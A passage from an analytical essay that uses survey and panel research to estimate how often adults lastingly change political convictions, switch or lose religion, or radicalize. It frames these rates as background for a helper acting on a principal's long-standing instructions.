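Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each panel three times over four years. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of them were wavering, about 129 should have kept the new answer in the third survey, and 147 did. They conclude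 that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

That count is probably about half the true number. Some of the 257 people had lastingly changed and were not wavering, so fewer than 129 would have kept the new answer by chance. If 37 people had lastingly changed and half of the other 220 kept the new answer by chance, the total would be 147. Those 37 people would be 1.6% of the sample over two years, which is still a small share.

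Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. On the other 108 they found some, but they estimated that less than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% on any. By the same reasoning, these figures should perhaps be doubled. Their method also misses any change that all or nearly all of the population makes together.

### Which views change

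Some of the largest changes in people's answers did not reflect changes in conviction. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of any question, but only because a new president took office between two of the surveys. A person could trust one president and distrust the next without changing any political beliefs.

Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in individuals' answers to all six questions about gay rights, during years when Democratic leaders and some Republican ones came out in favor of gay marriage. Support for legalizing marijuana was also growing, but they found little lasting change in individuals' views on it and attributed the trend mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Answers to most questions about gender, race and civil liberties showed no lasting change.

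Changes in public commitments were more likely to last than changes in private opinions. People who start going to church, for example, make friends there, which makes it easier to keep going. Changes of party were also more likely to last than changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were. By age 30, there was no longer any evidence of lasting change in how liberal or conservative people said they were.

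### Longer panels

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. They also tested each panel separately, and the results favored the settled model far more often. Only three questions had results favoring updating in all three panels: whether people read a newspaper, keep a gun at home and go to bars, none of which is a moral conviction. But each panel contains fewer people than the three combined, so a change that only one person in a hundred makes can easily go undetected.

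Four years is also a short time. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six panels from five countries, which followed people for 3 to 36 years. He added a third model, in which each person changes gradually at a constant rate, and that rate and the direction differ between people. This model fit best for most questions, and simple updating fit best for none.

| Test | Length | Settled position | Lasting change | Inconclusive |
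|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey: 183 questions | 4 years | 41% | 59% | – |
| Vaisey and Kiley: 536 tests of the same questions | 4 years | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Lersch: 428 questions | 3 to 36 years | 26% | 69% | 4% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a question counts as showing lasting change if the method detects any, however small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues make this point in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, their reply to Lersch. They note that people in his panels changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, on average. At that pace, they would change by about 0.2 standard deviations in the 30 years between the woman's two instructions.

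Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much people change. They combined the American and international panels, for a total of 609 questions, and fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time. After setting aside short-term fluctuation, they divided the remaining variance into lasting differences between people and change within people. Change within people accounted for 9% of that variance on the median question and 26% at most. The share was very low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties. Dropping the last survey from a panel usually lowered the share, so people seem to keep changing as researchers follow them for longer.

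Change can account for 9% of the variance whether or not anyone switches sides. For example, suppose a question divides 100 people into two equal camps. If 13 people move steadily from one camp to the other over three surveys and the other 87 never move, change accounts for about 9% of the variance. It also accounts for about 9% if nobody crosses but everyone moves two-fifths of the distance between the camps, half of them toward the middle and half away from it.

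In the General Social Survey, change also accounted for more of the variance among people without a college degree than among graduates on over 80% of the questions. For how liberal or conservative people called themselves, the share was almost four times as large. College may settle people's political views, or people who finish college may already have settled views.

### From college to old age

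The best-known long study of political convictions began in the 1930s, when the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed students at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, and many became more liberal at college. In a mock presidential vote in 1936, 62% of first-year students chose the Republican, compared with 15% of those in their last two years.

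Researchers interviewed the women again in the 1960s and the 1980s. They hoped to reach about 400 by telephone in the last round, according to the project description on Grantome. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb reported in 1991 that most of the women had remained liberal. In the 1984 presidential election they favored the Democrat by about three to one, although they were around 70 and most were well off. So a large share of these women turned against their parents' politics within four years, and most of those who did still held their new views fifty years later.

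That pattern fits the impressionable years hypothesis, which holds that people's political views are most changeable in late adolescence and early adulthood. It is a political counterpart of Inglehart's formative-years hypothesis. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested it on American election panels conducted between 1956 and 1980. After correcting for measurement error, they found that openness to change dropped soon after early adulthood and then stayed low. They found no support for the rival idea that people become steadily more resistant throughout life. If they are right, a woman who hires a helper at 30 is already past the most changeable period of her political life.

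*Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions* (Sears and Funk, 1999) also found little change, this time in people who were already adults. Across four surveys of the same 1,272 people between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement, participants' party and ideology were highly stable. The participants came from the Terman study, which had selected them as children for their high intelligence. If educated people change less, the general population may be less stable.

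### Do people grow more conservative?

The political scientists Peterson, Smith and Hibbing tested the old saying that people start out liberal and become conservative. They used a study that surveyed high school students and their parents in 1965 and again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Gayman (2019) reports in *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time* that about three-quarters of the 935 people who remained at the end had stable views. Over the 32 years, about 20% became more conservative and 5% more liberal. The students were about 18 at the start, so some of that change probably took place in their impressionable years.

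Comparisons between age groups show a similar drift. The economist Sam Peltzman averaged many years of American surveys and found that 26% of 25-year-olds called themselves conservative, compared with 36% of 45-year-olds and 41% of 75-year-olds, according to Chicago Booth. The shares of liberals at those ages were 34%, 25% and 20%. Peltzman argues that differences between generations do not explain the pattern. If he is right, at least 15% of people come to call themselves conservative between the ages of 25 and 75, and more do if others move the opposite way.

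In Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, by contrast, the sociologist Nicholas Danigelis describes surveys in which older people's attitudes became more liberal. On race and the civil liberties of communists, their attitudes moved further than younger people's did. Danigelis suggests that older people "had further to go" because they started with more negative views of other races.

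Both findings could be true. People probably judge how conservative they are by comparing themselves with the people around them. A woman who slowly becomes more tolerant while her society changes faster may start calling herself conservative without turning against anything she used to believe. A helper should therefore pay more attention to what a principal supports than to the political label they use.

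### Switching parties

Party loyalty is easier to observe, but there are few recent figures on how many adults switch parties over ten years or more. Evidence from shorter periods suggests that loyalties remain stable even when the parties themselves change. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* describes a study that found no faster turnover of party loyalties in the United States as Donald Trump transformed the Republican Party and a progressive wing grew in the Democratic Party.

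Party affiliation is also an unreliable guide to conviction. A liberal Republican who becomes a Democrat may have switched because she noticed that the Democratic Party now fit her unchanged convictions better. Someone who stays loyal to a party while it reverses its position on trade or war may have changed their convictions much more.

### Do values change convictions?

If changes in values or personality drove changes in conviction, a helper could treat them as a warning that someone's convictions might change. The evidence suggests that the link with values is real but weak. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values and social attitudes* (2025) followed 1,044 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. It tested whether people whose values had moved away from their usual level later changed their attitudes to marriage, income equality, euthanasia and foreigners, and whether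 attitudes changed before values did.

Values and attitudes seemed to influence each other, with values having the stronger influence. But the effects were small, partly because neither changed much. They appeared most often for attitudes toward marriage and income equality and least often for attitudes toward euthanasia and foreigners. The study treats these effects as causal, but an event such as a divorce could change someone's values quickly and their view of marriage more slowly, without either change causing the other.

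*Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) found that changes in personality did not predict changes in social or religious attitudes. It used a survey of 7,610 Australian twins and siblings aged 19 to 78, 5,904 of whom were surveyed again about ten years later. Their attitudes were often more stable than their personality traits, even though almost half of the sample had meanwhile had children or changed their marital status, job or education. The adult questionnaire didn't measure the Big Five traits, but the result was the same in a smaller sample of about 300 pairs of young twins, whose questionnaire included openness.

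### How many people reverse a central conviction

None of these studies gives the share of adults who lastingly reverse a central conviction. Surveys use the same questions for everyone and don't record which convictions are central to each respondent.

Roughly 30% of adults, at most, lastingly change their answer to a typical question about morals or politics over 30 years. This estimate assumes that as many as 2% change every two years and that each person changes only once. In Peterson, Smith and Hibbing's study, 25% changed their general outlook in 32 years. Both figures include people who only moved from moderate to conservative or from "agree" to "strongly agree", so outright reversals must be less common.

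Central convictions are probably even more stable if they resemble values. Lake and colleagues found that a value is most stable in the people who rate it most important. The share of people who reverse any one central conviction over 30 years is therefore probably well below a quarter, but these surveys cannot show whether it is closer to 2% or 15%.

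## Religious conversion and loss of faith

Changes in a central commitment are easiest to count in religion, because surveys regularly ask people which religion they grew up in and which they belong to now. About a third of American adults give two different answers. But many of them had little faith to begin with or switched before they were adults, so only a small part of that third is relevant to someone like the woman's helper.

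### Three kinds of religious change

Counts of religious change combine three kinds of change. The first is a change of label, as when a man who never goes to church ticks "Anglican" on one form and "no religion" on the next. The second is a gradual gain or loss of belief. The third is a conversion that reorganizes a person's life, as it did for the woman in the example.

Religious labels are a poor guide to belief. In *Religious Switchers*, McDonald (2017) analyzed New Zealand election surveys that included questions on religion. Only 57% of people who ticked "no religion" said they had no religious beliefs, and 9% called themselves somewhat or very religious. Among Anglicans, 58% never attended services apart from weddings, funerals and baptisms.

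Gradual change in religiousness is very common. *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 American adults. In it, 28% said they had become more religious over their lives, 29% said they had become less religious, and 21% said their religiousness had gone up and down. Most of these people presumably kept the same religious label.

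Conversions that reorder a person's life are harder to define. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) define a spiritual conversion as one in which the self becomes identified with a spiritual force, and they distinguish it from a gradual increase in religiousness. Such a conversion can still happen gradually. *Defining Transformative Experiences* cites William James's "volitional" type, in which the new life builds up piece by piece. A conversion can also happen without a change of religion, since a lifelong Catholic who gives up a career to enter a monastery is still a Catholic.

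### How many people have switched since childhood

The share of people who have switched religion depends on how finely researchers divide religions. In the American survey, 35% of adults had switched since childhood if all Protestants count as one group and everyone without a religion counts as another. Separating Protestants into families such as Baptists and Lutherans, and people without a religion into atheists, agnostics and "nothing in particular", raises the figure to 49%. Counting all Christians as one group lowers it to 28%.

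*Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) used that broadest definition to compare 36 countries. The share who had switched was 50% in South Korea, 36% in the Netherlands and 21% in Brazil, but no more than 5% in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand. A rate from one country can therefore be off by a factor of ten when applied to another.

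Most people who switch religious affiliation leave religion altogether. In the United States, 20.2% of adults grew up with a religion and now have none, while 3.5% grew up without one and now have one. But far fewer people grow up without a religion, and about a quarter of them have since joined one, which is similar to the share of people raised with a religion who now have none. Someone raised without a religion, as the woman was, is therefore not especially unlikely to change.

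### Why this is not an adult rate

Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* reports that 46% of Americans who have switched religion since childhood did so as children or teenagers, and 85% had done so by age 30. If 15% of the 35% of adults who have switched did so after 30, that is only about 5% of all adults.

The lifetime figure is somewhat higher, because many people in the survey were still young and could switch later. Among Americans aged 65 and over who grew up with a religion, 24% now have a different one or none. Far more of them switched before 30 than after, so 12% is a rough upper limit on the share who switched after 30.

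Comparisons between age groups also suggest that most switching happens early. In most of the 36 countries, similar shares of younger and older adults had switched. In Singapore, the share was 29% among both adults under 35 and those over 50. If people switched at a steady pace throughout life, a much larger share of the older group would have switched, unless younger generations switch much faster. Younger generations do seem to switch faster in some places, such as Colombia, where 34% of the youngest adults had switched but only 14% of the oldest.

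These figures rely on people's recollections, which may be wrong about when they stopped believing or how religious their childhood was. They also miss anyone who left a religion and later returned, because that person's answers about childhood and current religion match. Many countries have no data on when people switch. Pew Research Center (2025) used 117 surveys to study switching worldwide but had no data on the age at which people switched.

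### What panel studies add

Panel studies survey the same people more than once, so they don't rely on people's memory of their earlier religion. McDonald combined three panels of New Zealanders, each surveyed twice, three years apart, between 2002 and 2011. By the second survey, 5.8% of those who had a religion at the first had none, and 14.6% of those who had none at the first named one. The table shows how both rates varied with age.

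| Age at the start | Left religion within three years | Took up a religion within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| 30–39 | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 40–49 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 50–59 | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| 60–69 | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| 70 and over | 2.1% | 19.4% |

If we combine the rates for leaving over time, about half of religious 30-year-olds would leave religion at least once by 60. That is more than four times the upper limit based on older Americans' memories. New Zealand is a less religious country, but most of the gap probably comes from people who move back and forth between having a religion and having none. *How can big data shape the field of non-religion studies?* describes these people as "liminal nones". Almost 8% of people in New Zealand moved in one direction or the other, but the two flows nearly canceled out, so the share without a religion rose by only about 1 percentage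 point.

American panels show signs of the same wavering. Burge found in *How Religion Data From The Year 2022 Compares To 2020* that 14% of people gave a different answer after two years. If all those changes were lasting and continued at the same pace, the figure after four years would be about 26%. But Christianity Today's *Plenty of the 'Nones' Actually Head Back to Church* (2018) reports a four-year figure of 18.9% from an earlier panel in the same survey program. Both figures would fit if about 9% of people gave inconsistent answers whatever the interval and another 2.5% a year really changed.

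Even 2.5% a year overstates how often people change faith, because both panels counted moves between atheist, agnostic and "nothing in particular". About 48% of agnostics changed their answer within four years, but most of them switched to atheist or "nothing in particular", and fewer than 5% became Protestant or Catholic. Only around 10% of Protestants, Catholics and Jews changed their answer.

Of the 191 people in the New Zealand panels who left their religion, 136 had never attended services. Among people who attended at least once a month, only 0.8% left within three years, a rate that would add up to about 8% over 30 years. This probably understates how many committed believers eventually leave, because some first stop attending and only stop identifying with their religion years later, when they no longer count as regular attenders.

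Most people who took up a religion also seem to have changed little. Well over half of them named the Anglican or Presbyterian church, where most members never attend. Only 17 of the 961 people who started with no religion moved to the Baptists, to smaller or more distinctive Christian groups, or to Christianity without a denomination. Attendance is generally higher in those groups, so we would expect to find conversions like the woman's there.

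### What happens to personality

Converts often describe themselves as new people, but their broad traits seem to change little. In their research review *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded that core traits stay much the same after conversion, while goals, values, beliefs and identity can change profoundly. For example, a convert may be as anxious or as organized as before but pursue different goals.

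Later work found some changes in traits. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used a nine-year panel of 31,604 New Zealanders to compare people before and after they converted or left religion. According to a summary on the religion website Patheos, converts showed no unusual changes beforehand, but afterward became more conscientious, more neurotic and higher in honesty-humility, which covers modesty and a lack of greed. People who left religion began changing before they left, becoming less agreeable and, like converts, higher in honesty-humility.

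These results are consistent with the 1999 review, since a panel that large can detect changes too small for a friend to notice. Oddly, honesty-humility rose both in people who found religion and in people who lost it, perhaps because reconsidering their faith makes people more honest with themselves, whichever way they decide. The timing of the changes is more useful to a helper, because if a principal's personality starts to shift before they leave a religion, leaving may be a late sign of a change already under way.

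Losing faith can also affect people in opposite ways. The British Psychological Society describes a three-year study of people who lost their faith. Those who were extraverted and psychologically healthy beforehand tended to become more resilient, while those who were neurotic and vulnerable were more likely to become distressed.

### What happens to values

Conversion seems to affect values more than traits. The psychologist Harry Hui and colleagues followed 711 Chinese people from 2009 to 2012 (reported in PsyPost, 2018). Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 converted. Neither personality nor values predicted who would convert. After converting, they valued helpfulness, honesty and forgiveness more, and they reported less anxiety and stress. The estimates are rough because only 46 people converted, but the researchers measured values before anyone converted, so the result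 doesn't rely on converts' memories.

People who leave religion keep some of its values, at least for a while. Researchers who followed American teenagers into their mid-to-late twenties compared those who stayed religious, those who left, and those who had never been religious. ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?* reports that those who stayed religious cared most about security, conformity and tradition, those who had never been religious cared least, and those who had left were in between. In The Conversation, the researchers call this a "religion residue effect". It was strongest among former evangelical Protestants and faded with time after people left.

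A person can change faith abruptly while their values take years to change. A survey soon after someone leaves a religion would underestimate how far their values will eventually move. A helper acting for that person could also conclude too early that they still want most of what they wanted before.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’* reports that, in the same research, young people who became religious placed more importance on security than even those who had been religious all along. The study could not establish whether religion had taught them to value security or had attracted people who already did. If they already valued security, their conversion reflected an existing value and was a smaller change than it appears.

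After people leave religion, its influence seem to persist less in their political views than in their values. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* combines eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. Adults who had left religion were more liberal than religious people and, in the pooled samples, also more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one sample of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion predicted a more liberal outlook later. A helper might therefore see a principal's political donations change well before their attachment to security or tradition does.

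### How long intense conversions last

Many people who join a demanding religious group soon leave it. The best-known figures come from *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study by the British sociologist Eileen Barker of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Barker tracked about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% never joined, although critics at the time accused the church of brainwashing its recruits. Around 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

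More than half of those who joined had left within two years. Most recruits were young adults, and older converts may be more likely to stay. Still, if the woman had asked her helper to sign over her savings in her first few months with the community, the helper would have had good reason to suggest waiting. Her claim to be left to decide alone would be weaker if she were likely to regret the gift by the following year, and stronger after ten years of membership.

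By contrast, some people say that a single experience transformed them. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca used a newspaper story to find people who had changed profoundly in a short time, and interviewed 55 of them for *Quantum Change* (2001). Some described a mystical experience and others a sudden insight. Many, but not all, of the experiences were religious.

Miller and C'de Baca also asked participants to rank a list of values twice, once as they would have before the experience and once as they would now. The men's top three changed from wealth, adventure and achievement to spirituality, personal peace and family. The women's changed from family, independence and career to growth, self-esteem and spirituality. On Schwartz's circle, the men's old priorities belong mostly to self-enhancement, so a threshold based only on the axis from openness to conservation could miss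 much of their change.

About ten years later, C'de Baca and Paula Wilbourne interviewed 30 of the 55 again and found that the changes had generally lasted. But people who had gone back to their old lives might well have been harder to find or less willing to talk. If the change had lasted in all 30 and in none of the other 25, it would have lasted in 55% of the original group.

The study's larger weakness is that everyone in it volunteered because they believed they had been transformed, so it cannot show how common such experiences are or how often they have no lasting effect. Participants also made the "before" rankings from memory. Many religious groups encourage members to describe their conversion as a rescue from an empty or sinful life, and people who often tell the story that way may come to remember it that way. Barker's figures avoid this problem because they begin with everyone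 who attended, including the great majority who had no conversion to describe.

### Two lives

The American journalist Dorothy Day became a Catholic in 1927, when she was 30. In her early twenties she had written for socialist newspapers and gone to jail for protesting for women's suffrage. Her conversion ended her relationship with her daughter's father, an anarchist who wanted nothing to do with religion. In her autobiography, *The Long Loneliness* (1952), she recalls fearing that joining the church, which she saw as an ally of the rich, meant betraying the workers. But in 1933 she helped found the Catholic Worker movement, which ran a newspaper and houses for the poor, and she was still going to jail for protests in her seventies. It is doubtful that she meets the threshold of a one-standard-deviation shift toward conservation, because she came to accept the church's authority but kept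 defying the state's. She stopped rejecting religion but stayed committed to workers and the poor, so a helper told to support strikers when she was 25 could have gone on doing so for the rest of her life.

Charles Templeton, a Canadian, changed in the opposite direction. In the 1940s he was one of North America's leading evangelists, and he toured Europe with Billy Graham to win converts. Doubts about the Bible led him to study at a seminary, but they persisted. In 1957, in his early forties, he left the ministry and declared himself an agnostic. He later worked as a newspaper editor, broadcaster and politician, and in 1996 he published *Farewell to God*, in which he explained why he rejected Christianity. He clearly passes the threshold for reversing a central commitment, since he had organized his life around persuading people of a faith he later argued against. If at 30 he had told a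 helper to fund missionaries whatever happened, the instruction would have become as awkward as the woman's. But he doesn't seem to have lost moral traits such as honesty or compassion. In an interview near the end of his life with the Christian writer Lee Strobel, he still spoke of Jesus with such affection that he wept.

Both stories rely partly on memoirs, but the main events were public and other people recorded them at the time. They also show why the number of religious switches is a poor measure of how many people change greatly. A survey would record one change of religion for each of them, although only Templeton turned against his life's work.

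### How many conversions are large changes

The American figures suggest that 5% to 12% of adults lastingly change religion after age 30. Most probably don't reverse a central commitment. In New Zealand, 71% of those who left religion had never attended services. People who move into another religion may be more committed, since 48% of Americans who did so said that feeling called to a new faith was a very important reason. If a fifth to two-fifths of lasting changes reverse a central commitment, then about 1% to 5% of adults go through such a conversion or loss of faith after 30. Those fractions are a judgment, because no survey measures them directly.

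Younger adults switch at a higher rate. About 14% of Americans switch between the end of their teens and 30, so the same fractions would give about 3% to 5% in little more than a decade.

Changes within a religion could raise these estimates. Someone who goes from a relaxed Protestant church to a strict one, or from occasional Mass to a monastery, may change as much as the woman did without being counted. In countries where almost nobody changes religion, such conversions may be the main kind. But some people who reorder their lives around a new faith, as Day did, keep the commitments a helper would have instructions about.

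For a 30-year-old in a country like the United States, a reasonable range is 1% to 5% over the next 30 years, or between one adult in 3,000 and one in 600 each year if spread evenly.

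## Radicalization and leaving extremism

Radicalization is the process of coming to hold extreme political or religious beliefs, typically including the belief that violence for the cause is justified. Like religious conversion, it can reorganize a person's whole life, but it is much rarer. Estimates of how rare depend on who is counted, because thousands of times more people say they approve of violence than act on it.

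### Belief and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat belief and action as two separate pyramids. The belief pyramid has people with no interest in a cause at the bottom, then sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. A person can be high on one and low on the other. Someone may approve of violence for decades without doing anything for the cause, or follow a brother into a violent group without much interest in its ideas.

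Both the opinion pyramid and the action pyramid matter to a helper. A principal who radicalizes only in opinion may never break a law, but may still want to cut off old friends and give money to new causes.

### How many people act

The main American source is PIRUS, a database of extremists kept by START, a research consortium on terrorism. According to START's *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS) data now available*, it covers people whose radicalization led them to commit ideologically motivated crimes, violent or not, or to associate with an extremist organization. *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)*, by Jensen, Kane and Akers, lists 3,203 such people between 1948 and 2021, or about 1.2 per 100,000 of today's adults. That rate is too low because PIRUS is a sample.

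The most recent years allow a better estimate, because the latest update added 955 people whom prosecutors charged with extremist crimes from 2019 to 2021. The United States had about 258 million adults in 2020, so the yearly rate is:

1. 955 people / 3 years = 318 people a year
2. 318 / 258,000,000 adults = 0.00000123
3. 0.00000123 × 100,000 = 0.12 per 100,000 adults a year

Over 30 years, that would add up to 3.7 per 100,000 adults, or about one in 27,000. This rate may be high even as a measure of people who act on extremist beliefs, because the three years include the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, after which prosecutors charged hundreds of people.

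The rate based on European arrests is nearly the same. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* lists 486 arrests for terrorism offenses in 2025, up from 449 in 2024 and 426 in 2023. Many of those arrested had not attacked anyone. Of the 347 people arrested for jihadist offenses, 91 were suspected of spreading propaganda and 11 of committing an attack. Some will turn out to be innocent, since European courts acquitted 99 terrorism defendants in 2025 and convicted 406.

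The highest rates come from the war in Syria and Iraq. In January 2015, the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation estimated how many people had left each European country to fight there.

| Group | People | Population | Period | Rate per 100,000 over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans charged with extremist crimes | 955 | 258 million adults | 2019–2021 | 0.37 |
| People arrested for terrorism offenses in the EU | 486 | 450 million | 2025 | 0.11 |
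| Fighters from Belgium | 440 | 11 million | 2011–2014 | 4.0 |
| Fighters from France | 1,200 | 66 million | 2011–2014 | 1.8 |
| Fighters from Germany | 500–600 | 81 million | 2011–2014 | 0.7 |

Even in Belgium, only one person in 25,000 went to fight abroad. But a war that attracts volunteers can multiply the rate several times within a few years, so the rate from a decade without such a war doesn't reliably predict the rate in the next decade.

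All these counts miss people who join extremist groups and stay within the law. Germany's domestic intelligence agency tries to count them too. For 2024 it reported about 117,000 right-wing, left-wing and Islamist extremists, or roughly one adult in 600. It considered 15,300 of the 50,250 right-wing extremists to be oriented toward violence. The total depends heavily on whom the agency classes as extremist, since it includes about 20,000 members of the AfD, a large opposition party that disputes the label.

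### How many people approve of violence

Surveys of belief produce far larger numbers. Since 2022, researchers at the University of California, Davis have asked a panel of American adults every year whether force or violence is justified to advance particular political aims, such as stopping voter fraud or police violence. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who considered it usually or always justified for at least one of 17 aims was 32.8% in 2022, 25.3% in 2023 and 26.2% in 2024.

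Very few of these people said they would act. *Single-year change in views of democracy and society* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.0% of respondents to the 2023 survey were very or completely willing to damage property for a political aim, 2.2% to injure someone and 1.8% to kill someone. Even those figures are hard to believe. If 1.8% of American adults meant it, more than four million people would be ready to kill for politics, yet prosecutors charge only a few hundred people a year with extremist crimes of any kind.

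Some respondents probably read the questions differently from how the researchers meant them. In 2022, the aim with the most approval was "to reinforce the police", at 18.3%, and people who chose it may have been thinking of lawful force by officers. Asking about many aims also raises the share of people who endorse violence for at least one. If people who reject all violence ticked the wrong box on 1% of questions, about 16% of them would be counted as endorsing violence in a survey with 17 aims.

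Other respondents hardly read the questions. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people, using more specific questions and accounting for whether respondents were paying attention. They estimated support for partisan violence at between 2% and 3%. The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%, at least six times too high. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, which asked about specific crimes against political opponents, found similar support, from 3% for assault down to 1.7% for murder.

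Dropping everyone who fails an attention check may also drop some sincere supporters of violence, and Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* that researchers don't agree on how to use these checks. Part of the gap between the surveys also comes from what they asked, since support for attacking the other party is narrower than support for violence for any of 17 causes. Still, 3% is a better estimate than 25% of the share of Americans whose support for violence resembles radicalization.

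### Do the same people approve a year later?

Among people who answered the Davis researchers' questions in both 2022 and 2023, the share endorsing violence for at least one aim fell by 6.8 percentage points. At most about four-fifths of those who endorsed it in 2022 can therefore have done so again in 2023, and the proportion would be lower if anyone newly endorsed it that year. The yearly totals don't show how many people endorsed violence both times.

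The true figure is probably lower, because people moved in both directions. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and change in support for political violence*, combined answers to 35 questions into one score for each of the panel's 9,385 members. Over the year, support for violence fell for 19.9% of them, rose for 14.2% and stayed about the same for 65.9%. Most of those shifts were far too small to count as radicalization or deradicalization.

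Careless answers could produce much of this movement. Suppose that 30 people in 1,000 truly approve of violence and another 100 pick "yes" or "no" at random. In the first survey, about 80 people say yes, 50 of them at random. A year later, all 30 true supporters say yes again, but only about 25 of the 50 careless ones do. Nearly a third of the apparent supporters seem to have stopped approving of violence, although nobody has changed their mind.

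People's own reports of change are just as doubtful. In the 2023 survey, 6.0% said their political beliefs had "changed a lot" in the past year, but their average support for violence was the same as the year before. If a random 6% of adults changed that much every year, 84% would change at least once in 30 years, which is far too many to fit the long-term studies of political convictions.

National totals have changed little since then. In *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used a longer list of 20 aims and found that the share of respondents who endorsed violence for at least one of them rose from 32.3% in 2024 to 35.6% in 2025.

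### New values or a new outlet for old ones

Radicalization might change a person's values, or it might give their existing values and temperament a new outlet. Two French scholars, Gilles Kepel and Olivier Roy, have argued for years over which is true of French jihadists. Kepel emphasizes ideology, arguing that a strict form of Islam taught people to reject the society around them before some turned to violence. Roy thinks the jihadists were already rebels and took up jihad because it was the cause available to them. In *Jihad and Death* (2017), he points out that about a quarter of them were converts, about half had a record of petty crime, and few had been devout for long.

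Recent arrests fit Roy's account better. Europol reports that young extremists often have only a superficial grasp of the ideology they claim. Some mix jihadist and far-right ideas, and others seem fixated on violence itself. In an experiment by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe, violent political language increased support for violence mainly among people who were already aggressive in everyday life.

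There is also some evidence that social exclusion can harden commitments. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) studied 38 young Muslim men in Barcelona who had expressed some willingness to support jihadist violence. Each played a computer game of catch in which the other players either included him or left him out. The men who were left out became more willing to fight and die for issues they had not previously held sacred. The experiment was small and measured only what the men said shortly after the game, so it doesn't show whether this change in priorities lasted.

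To settle the question, researchers would need to measure people's values before they radicalize, but radicalization is too rare for that. At the American rate above, a panel that followed 10,000 adults for 30 years would include, on average, fewer than one person charged with an extremist crime. Most evidence therefore comes from studying people after they have acted, when they, their friends and their lawyers all have reasons to tell the story in a particular way.

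The distinction may matter less to a helper. A principal who has always valued loyalty may now express it by devoting themselves entirely to an extremist movement, and may give the helper instructions that their younger self would have condemned.

### Age and speed

People who act on extreme beliefs are mostly young. Those arrested in the EU in 2025 ranged in age from 12 to 79, with an average of 27. Of the 463 whose age is known, 130 were 18 or younger.

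The change can also be fast. An earlier START report, *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018), estimated that Americans who tried to join foreign conflicts in 2016 had taken a little over a year to do so from their first steps toward extremism, down from about 18 months a decade earlier. These estimates cover only people who went on to act, so they leave out anyone who spent twenty years becoming an extremist in private. But they suggest that radicalization can change a person's values in months by as much as ordinary drift would in decades, if it ever did.

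From these figures, we can roughly estimate that 0.15% to 0.3% of 30-year-olds would become extremists in the next 30 years. If one German adult in 600 is an extremist at any time, and people stay extremists for ten years on average, about one adult in 6,000 becomes one each year. The ten years are a guess, and an average of five would double the rate. We also assume that between half and three-quarters of extremists start before 30. The estimate is well below the 1% to 5% who go through a religious conversion or loss of faith that reverses a central commitment, but many times higher than the share who would ever face charges.

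### Leaving and going back

Researchers distinguish disengagement, giving up extremist activity, from deradicalization, giving up the beliefs behind it. People can do the first without the second, as many former paramilitary prisoners did in Northern Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the authorities released about 450 of these prisoners early, and over the next decade they sent only about 5% back to prison. Many of the others still wanted the united Ireland or continued union with Britain they had fought for, but they had stopped using violence to get it.

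Nobody knows what share of extremists eventually quit, because people who drift away from a movement seldom leave a record. Reoffending is easier to measure, and it is uncommon. Renard (2020) examined more than 500 people convicted of jihadist offenses in Belgium since 1990 and found that fewer than 5% returned to terrorism. By comparison, 71% of prisoners released in 34 American states in 2012 were rearrested within five years, though for any kind of crime.

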